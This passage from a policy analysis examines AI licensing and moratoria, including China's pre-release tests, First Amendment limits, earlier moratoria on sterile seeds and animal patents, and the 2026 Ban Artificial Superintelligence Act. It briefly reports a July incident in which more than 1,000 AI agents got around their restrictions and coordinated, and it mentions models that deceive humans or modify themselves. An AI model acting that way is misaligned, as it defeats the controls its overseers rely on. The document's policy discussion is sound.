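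The tests mostly concern the service's output. Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, applicants should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The list of unacceptable content begins with material that violates "core socialist values" and includes discrimination and breaches of privacy.

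China's system shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services before they launch. It is weaker evidence that such reviews would catch dangerous capabilities, because a model could pass a test of its political answers and still write effective exploits. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a developer does not need this approval to use an exploit-writing model internally.

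The Australian government said on 10 November that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI companies operating in the country, with independent evaluation and a new regulator, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not published a bill, and the duties it has announced do not include approval before release.

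### Is a model a form of speech?

An American licence would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, government measures that block speech before publication. The challenge would depend on whether a model, or what it produces, counts as speech.

The leading dispute over software began when Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he wrote as a student. The government treated encryption as a weapon and required an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. The decision is therefore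 not binding, and the Supreme Court has never decided how far software counts as speech.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train and run a model, since engineers read and discuss them, but not the weights. Nobody communicates by discussing the weights, which are billions of separate numbers that instruct a machine, much as object code does.

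Opponents of licensing reply that a language model's function is itself expressive. People use models to write essays and political arguments, and the Supreme Court has protected the right to receive speech as well as to speak. It has also protected companies' spending on political messages. On this view, a government that keeps a model off the market also restricts its users' speech, regardless of who developed the model.

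This objection is strong against a licence that depends on a model's opinions, as China's does. It is weaker against a refusal to license an exploit-writing model, because an exploit does damage by making a computer do something, whether or not anyone reads it. Since *Bernstein*, American courts have often upheld limits on what software does, even while accepting that code can be expressive. Mark and Scher cite a case in which a court upheld an engineer's indictment for illegally exporting nuclear simulation software.

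### What kind of licence would survive?

If a court did treat a model or its answers as speech, the outcome would depend on what the regulator tested for. A rule that targets certain subjects or views must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few rules meet that standard. A rule that applies regardless of the message needs only a substantial connection to an important interest. A test of whether a model can take over a network looks like the second kind of rule, while a test of whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon looks more like the first, because the regulator has to judge the content of the answer.

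The government can sometimes meet even the stricter test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher argue that a government could use the same reasoning to defend controls on models that would help terrorists make biological weapons. They expect controls aimed at the risk of a model escaping human control to be harder to defend, because some judges may find that risk too speculative.

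A licensing scheme that restricts speech based on its content also needs clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a court. The government must justify any refusal, which makes it hard to require developers to justify a release instead. A law could probably still make a developer run tests and hand over the results, but if the results were inconclusive, the government would have to prove its case in court. A scheme that ignored content would not need these safeguards.

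Of the two American bills, Anthropic's draft is legally safer on this point, because a judge decides before the model stops. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary and sets short deadlines, but a developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until a final order follows, unless it claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A developer that accepted the law but thought a particular order violated its right to speak might have to wait several weeks to go to court, and a court could find that too long.

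Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend than licensing models. Academic papers are speech on almost any view, so the government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, the standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge, on similar grounds, to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published much the same information, so no higher court ruled on it.

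Supporters of classification can point to the Atomic Energy Act, which treats some nuclear research as secret from the moment someone creates it. Mark and Scher consider the Act a reasonable precedent, but they doubt that the government could yet produce evidence about AI comparable to its direct evidence of the bomb's destructiveness in *The Progressive* case. AI agents have since broken into several organisations, but Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by the leading laboratories caused widespread deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

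Critics of licensing can also argue that officials could use it to punish companies they dislike. A federal court found in August that officials in the current administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. An official with the power to refuse a licence could do the same less visibly, by finding fault with a disfavoured company's safety tests. Published standards and written reasons would make such abuse easier to prove, but the current voluntary review has neither.

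## What have moratoria on commercial use achieved?

A moratorium stops everyone it covers until a set date or until a stated condition is met, whereas a licensing regulator decides each application separately. Moratoria on commercial technologies have mostly held where few companies wanted to sell the product anyway. The most ambitious proposal for AI, a bill in the US Congress, would halt work on something that several very rich companies are trying to build, so the older cases are a limited guide to how it would turn out.

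### What a moratorium stops, and for how long

Suppose a legislature adopts a two-year moratorium on models that write exploits. Its effect depends on which activity it suspends:

- **Patents.** The company with the exploit-writing model cannot obtain a patent for two years, but anyone can still train and sell such a model.
- **Sale.** Customers cannot buy the model. The company can still use it internally and train stronger versions, and it may have a far more capable product ready on the day the moratorium ends.
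- **Development.** The company has to stop training. This is the only version that could keep the capability from existing, but it is also the hardest to police, because training happens in private.

A moratorium also has to bind someone. A statute binds people and companies within a country's jurisdiction. An international recommendation binds no one until governments act on it, and a voluntary pledge binds at most those who make it.

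A moratorium can end on a set date or when a condition is met. Anyone can check a date, but it arrives whether or not people have learned anything in the meantime. A condition can keep the moratorium in place until there is evidence, but somebody has to decide when that evidence is good enough. If a moratorium expires on a date, its supporters must win another vote to keep it, whereas under a safety condition the developer must produce the evidence to end it.

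### Sterile seeds

In March 1998 Delta and Pine Land, an American cotton seed company, and the US Department of Agriculture received a patent on a way to make crops produce sterile seeds. The company would treat its seed before sale with a chemical that set off a chain of added genes. The plant would grow normally, but the embryos in its own seeds would die. A farmer could sell the harvest but not replant it. Campaigners named the method "Terminator".

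In May 2000, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined, recommended that governments approve no field tests of the seeds until scientific data could justify them. They also recommended that governments approve no commercial use until strictly controlled assessments had examined the effects on ecosystems, farmers, food security and health, and had established the conditions for safe use. The members reaffirmed this position in 2006, after some governments had sought to assess the seeds case by case.

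No company has sold sterile seeds, but the moratorium probably explains only part of that. In October 1999, seven months before the recommendation, Monsanto publicly promised not to commercialise them. It was then trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, and had faced protests from farmers' groups and criticism from the head of the Rockefeller Foundation, which funds agricultural research. Nobody sold sterile seeds in the United States either, although the recommendation did not bind it.

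Seed companies also had other ways to make farmers buy new seed each year. Hybrid crops lose much of their yield when farmers replant them, and companies can use patents and contracts to sue farmers who save seed. The US Supreme Court upheld such a patent claim in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013). Sterile seeds would therefore have added only modestly to companies' profits, and they would have brought a lot of bad publicity.

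The moratorium did make a second attempt harder. Brazil's 2005 biosafety law, for example, bans patenting and licensing the technology as well as using and selling it. The condition for lifting the moratorium also discourages anyone from trying to meet it. A company needs data to justify a field test, but much of the best data would come from field tests. It would also have to pay for greenhouse studies without knowing what result would satisfy a government.

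### American animal patents

The Patent and Trademark Office announced in April 1987 that it would accept patents on genetically modified animals. Charlie Rose, a congressman from North Carolina, introduced a bill that August to suspend such patents for two years while Congress studied the ethical, economic and environmental questions. Senator Mark Hatfield also tried to stop the patents. Farmers worried about paying royalties on the offspring of patented livestock, and animal welfare and religious groups had moral objections.

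Congress did not enact a moratorium on animal patents. The Patent and Trademark Office granted Harvard's OncoMouse patent in April 1988. In September the House passed a different bill, which would have allowed animal patents but let farmers breed patented animals, and the Senate did not pass it.

The Office then granted no more animal patents until December 1992, so the country had something close to a moratorium without a law. A backlog and a shortage of trained examiners may explain the gap, though critics of animal patents suspected that the Office was also being politically cautious. Laboratories kept making genetically modified mice throughout, as one would expect, since even Rose's bill would have let scientists create the animals and companies sell them.

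Rose's exit condition was the easiest to check, because it required only that two years go by. Congress would probably have been no closer to a decision by then, since it debated the subject into the 1990s without passing a general law on animal patents.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Shobita Parthasarathy and colleagues suggested in *A Public Good?* (2010) that governments consider special patent rules for it, as the United States has for atomic energy. Other researchers wanted the main techniques kept out of private ownership. *Solar Climate Engineering and Intellectual Property* (2017), by Jesse Reynolds, Jorge Contreras and Joshua Sarnoff, proposed a voluntary commons whose members would share data and pledge not to use patents to block one another. No government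 appears to have adopted a specific limit on these patents.

In 2012 British researchers on a project called SPICE called off a plan to spray water from a balloon through a one-kilometre hose, partly because of a patent application. People connected with the project had filed it, which raised concerns about conflicts of interest. The researchers also cited the lack of rules for such experiments.

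Geoengineering had little commercial activity for years, and the simplest explanation is weak demand. Only governments were likely to buy planetary cooling, and none did. In 2010, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity also asked governments not to allow large geoengineering activities without an adequate scientific basis, but the request was not binding. Neither that request nor the academic proposals stopped investors once they began to see a market. Stardust, an Israeli-American start-up that plans to patent its reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025.

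A limit on patents would not have restrained Make Sunsets, an American company that released balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and sells "cooling credits". Its method is simple and it has no need to exclude imitators. Mexico's government responded to the release in January 2023 by announcing that it would ban such experiments.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) on 23 September 2026. The bill combines a permanent ban with a moratorium on development, followed by a licensing system.

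The proposed Sanders ban defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) reports that nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute such a system. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any that existed.

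The moratorium would cover development of systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan explains that it would begin immediately and end once the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

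The sponsors compare the penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. People could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that permanently dissolves a company.

Tom's Guide also reports that violators could forfeit intellectual property and assets connected with a violation. The sponsors' short summaries do not list this penalty. Unlike a patent exclusion, forfeiture would normally give the exclusive right to the government, which could enforce it or leave it unused. But the patent would already have made the method public. Taking the model's weights would matter more, provided the company had not given copies to anyone else. The rules on disposal would also be important, because the government often sells forfeited property, and selling the patent or the weights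 would make little sense.

### Which existing models would it cover?

Whether the ban would cover existing products depends on which people a model is compared with. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", according to the summary released with the first announcement on 3 September. It also covered any system that could easily be modified to reach that level. Leading models already match ordinary adults at translating, summarising, programming and many other written tasks, so this wording would probably have banned products already on sale.

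The sponsors had narrowed the definition by the time they introduced the bill. The definition in their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance "across most domains". If the comparison is with an average adult at a keyboard, the strongest current models may still qualify, since few adults can match them in law, medicine and programming or in the number of languages they can use. If a model has to beat the best specialists in most fields, probably none qualifies yet. A regulator would also have to decide what counts as a domain. A model that is excellent at 20 branches of mathematics but poor at running a small business might or might not qualify, depending on how the regulator divided the subjects.

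No model is publicly known to meet the test of being able to disempower humanity. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got around their restrictions and coordinated with one another. That was a serious failure of control, but it falls far short of overthrowing a government.

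Another part of the bill could reach further. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he also stressed recursive self-improvement, in which models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. According to Stan, however, self-modification is a warning sign in the sponsors' section-by-section summary, which suggests monitoring more than a ban.

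The difference matters because almost any chatbot can deceive someone, for instance by playing a dishonest seller in a negotiation exercise. Read literally, a ban on that capacity would cover most of the industry. Tom's Guide concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That conclusion is reasonable under the superintelligence definition but less certain under the precursor ban, unless the department set a high threshold for each characteristic.

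The 10^25 threshold is much clearer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. The moratorium is on development, so it would not by itself take those models off the market, but it would stop their successors. It might also stop useful maintenance, because a developer that finds its model helps hackers may need to train it further to fix the problem. The moratorium would need an exception for such repairs.

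Vague definitions are a particular problem in a criminal law because American courts can refuse to enforce one that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms apply to certain people who violate the law recklessly. This would give a developer a reason to avoid any test that might show its model had crossed the legal threshold, unless the law required the test.

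### Could anyone tell when to stop?

The Statement on Superintelligence is a short public appeal organised in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so the prohibition would exclude current models more clearly than the bill does.

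Only a new law could end the bill's ban on superintelligence, but its pause on other advanced AI has an exit condition. Sanders had used another kind of condition in a March 2026 bill, which would stop the construction of new data centres until legislation "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Congress, 2026).

| Moratorium | What would end it | Who would decide |
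|---|---|---|
| Sterile seeds, 2000 | Assessments establish the conditions for safe use | Each government |
| Animal patents, 1987 bill | Two years pass | Nobody needs to |
| New data centres, March 2026 bill | A law that protects the public from AI | Congress, and perhaps a court |
| Advanced AI, September 2026 bill | A fully staffed department and clear rules | Presumably the department, and perhaps a court |
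| Superintelligence, October 2025 Statement | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | The Statement does not specify |

People could check whether the department had issued rules, because the rules would be public. It would be harder to judge whether the department was "fully staffed", because large government departments nearly always have vacancies. If the condition required every post to be filled, the pause might never end. If it required only a secretary and a few senior officials, a president who wanted to end the pause could fill those posts quickly and issue lenient rules, while one who wanted to prolong it could leave them empty. Common Dreams reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", so he seems more likely to end the pause early with lenient rules than to prolong it.

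Even if everyone agreed that the department was working, that would show only that somebody was ready to check whether models were safe. A pause could reasonably end at that point if the approval system that follows is strict, but if the system is weak, the pause would be little more than a delay.

The Statement rightly makes safety and consent its conditions, but it gives no way to measure either. It does not specify which scientists count or how many must agree. Some experts doubt that current methods can produce superintelligence at all, and it is unclear how their views would count towards a consensus on making it safely. An opinion poll could measure public support, but the result would depend on the question. In the institute's own survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. A question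 about curing cancer might produce a different result. The European Patent Office's Board gave little weight to surveys on genetic engineering for similar reasons.

A three-paragraph appeal can reasonably leave the details to legislators. A statute could, for example, require three quarters of a standing scientific panel to endorse a published safety case in two votes a year apart, and then require Congress to approve the change. People could check whether the panel had voted, although they would argue over who sat on it.

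### Foreign competitors

Opponents of a national moratorium argue that it would give the lead to other countries. Roll Call quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The older cases are no answer to this objection. Sterile seeds stayed off the market in the United States, which is outside the treaty, because companies there had little reason to sell them, whereas laboratories in several countries badly want more powerful AI.

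Under the bill, the new department would work with the State Department to seek international agreements, and the United States would use export controls to stop other countries from developing superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes one possible agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, while people kept access to today's safe applications. Since the two countries do not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and verify how their owners use them.

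This is a good answer in principle. Advanced chips come from very few factories, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But it is much less clear how inspectors would detect a small team testing a forbidden idea on a few chips. The bill also starts the American pause immediately, whereas a treaty could take years, so foreign developers could catch up in the meantime. Congress could instead start the pause when China accepts matching limits. That would meet the objection about competition, but it would let Beijing decide whether the United States pauses at all.

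Supporters reply that an American lead is worth little if nobody can control what the winner builds. Whether this justifies the United States pausing alone depends on how likely a disaster is and whether a foreign developer would be more careful. If a less cautious laboratory elsewhere reached superintelligence during a two-year American pause, the pause would have made matters worse. But the pause would also slow foreign laboratories if they depended on copying American models.

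### Work that moves out of sight

Because the bill pauses development, it gives developers a motive to hide their work or move it abroad. They might also stay just below the threshold. Hiding a training run of 10^25 operations would be difficult for now, since it needs thousands of advanced chips running for weeks.

Concealment will get easier because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, and developers could then train it without reaching the threshold. A pause lasting several years would therefore cover less and less of the dangerous work unless officials could lower the threshold. U.S. Congress'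 *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier bill with a threshold of 10^26, allows for such a change by letting an official propose a new definition.

The threat of prison and dissolution would deter most established companies, which have a lot to lose and thousands of employees who might report them. But it would also discourage a company that had accidentally built a prohibited model from telling the government. An amnesty for developers who promptly reported such a model and handed it over would reduce that problem, but it would also weaken deterrence somewhat.

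### Pauses that never end

Some temporary bans become permanent without a formal decision, even when they include a review date. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the mid-1980s, with a review by 1990. The suspension is still in force, and many people think whales are better off because of it. Japan left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling.

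A pause can also end as planned. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on precautions that allowed most of the work to resume. The US government issued detailed guidelines in 1976. The pause was voluntary and lasted less than a year. The scientists who had called for it wanted to get back to their research, whereas a new AI department would have no such incentive to end a pause.

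Congress could reduce the risk of an endless pause by setting a maximum length, such as three years, after which the pause would end unless Congress renewed it. But developers might then wait it out while they bought chips and designed larger models, and the renewal vote would be an obvious target for their lobbyists.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence is unlikely to provide evidence on any of this soon. Some current employees of AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If both houses don't pass it before that Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
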